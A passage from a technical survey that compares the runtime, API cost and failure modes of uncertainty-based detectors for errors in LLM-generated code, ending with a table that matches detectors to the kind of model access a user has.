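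| LN-Entropy | 5 | 435.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 443.8 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 5 | 452.9 |

The timings don't include the same steps for every method. SAR and LN-Entropy both need five samples, yet SAR takes 5 seconds and LN-Entropy takes 435. SAR's time must leave out the sampling, so a user who doesn't already have the samples should expect SAR to take at least as long as LN-Entropy. SAPLMA's time probably leaves out the extraction of hidden states, because MIND also uses hidden states and spends nearly all of its 84 seconds on preparation. The semantic entropy probe is faster in use than its timing suggests, because it needs the samples only for training.

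None of these times include labelling programs to train a probe. Sampling also takes longer for code than these averages, because the five extra answers had about 45 tokens each, while the programs in Sharma and David's experiments had about 200.

Bouchard and colleagues report that, for GPT-4o on Python, generating one program costs $0.004, generating ten more costs $0.036, and using the judge adds between $0.002 and $0.010, depending on how many comparisons it makes. They describe the judge's cost as generally comparable to the cost of sampling or lower, but it is higher when a cheap model writes the code. Ten Python samples from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite cost $0.005, while judging them with the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash costs between $0.009 and $0.050.

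Users can take five samples instead of ten with little loss in accuracy. In most settings, the AUROC with five samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUROC with ten, though on SQL the functional equivalence rate was still improving at ten samples for some models. Using five samples cuts the maximum number of judge calls from 55 to 15 for functional entropy, and the number of calls from ten to five for the functional equivalence rate.

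He and colleagues break down the time that several sampling methods take per LiveCodeBench task, with ten programs from GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Sampling | Judge or other model | Inputs, execution and scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSDE, 10 inputs | 3 s | none | 3 s | 6 s |
| HonestCoder | 3 s | 7 s | 1 s | 11 s |
| Semantic entropy with a judge | 3 s | 10 s | under 1 s | 13 s |
| Incoherence, 1,000 inputs | 3 s | none | 24 s | 27 s |

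With three samples and three inputs, DSDE takes about 2 seconds. He et al. say this setting keeps 93% of DSDE's AUROC. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the setting keeps 82% of DSDE's advantage over guessing.

Ravuri's method is far more expensive because it samples 100 programs per task. At the price Bouchard and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, those samples would cost about $0.36 per task, not including the cost of generating inputs.

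### Choosing by what is available

Running tests is the best choice when the tests are trustworthy and there is a safe place to run the code, and Bouchard and colleagues agree. They recommend functional entropy when execution is impractical, for example because the code needs a private database. They also suggest having a judge group the programs and using generated tests to settle the doubtful cases, but they haven't tested this.

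Without such tests, the choice of detector depends mostly on the user's access to the model and whether they can run the programs it writes. Whichever detector they choose, they should label a sample of programs from their own tasks, because the scores alone don't show any of these failures.

| What is available | Detector to try first | How it fails | How the failure shows in labelled programs |
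|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities for one program | Minimum token negentropy, and P(True) if a second call is affordable | It flags long programs or harmless choices, and misses confident mistakes | Program length ranks the programs as well as the detector does, or the AUROC is close to 0.5 |
| Hidden states and labelled code | A simple probe, refitted for the model and type of task | It learns to recognize hard problems, or stops working when the model, prompt or task changes | The AUROC is near 0.5 among programs for the same problem, or falls on a new set of tasks |
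| Several samples, but nowhere to run them | Functional entropy with five samples | The model repeats a mistake, or the judge groups programs incorrectly | Wrong programs have high confidence, or the judge separates programs that are clearly equivalent |
| Several samples and a safe place to run them | DSDE, or the share of samples with the same execution signature | The model repeats a mistake, the inputs miss a difference, or the task has several valid outputs | Wrong programs agree on every input, new inputs split the groups, or correct programs disagree |
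| Only the text of one program | Verbalized confidence, as a last resort | The model gives nearly every program the same confidence | Correct and wrong programs mostly have tied scores |
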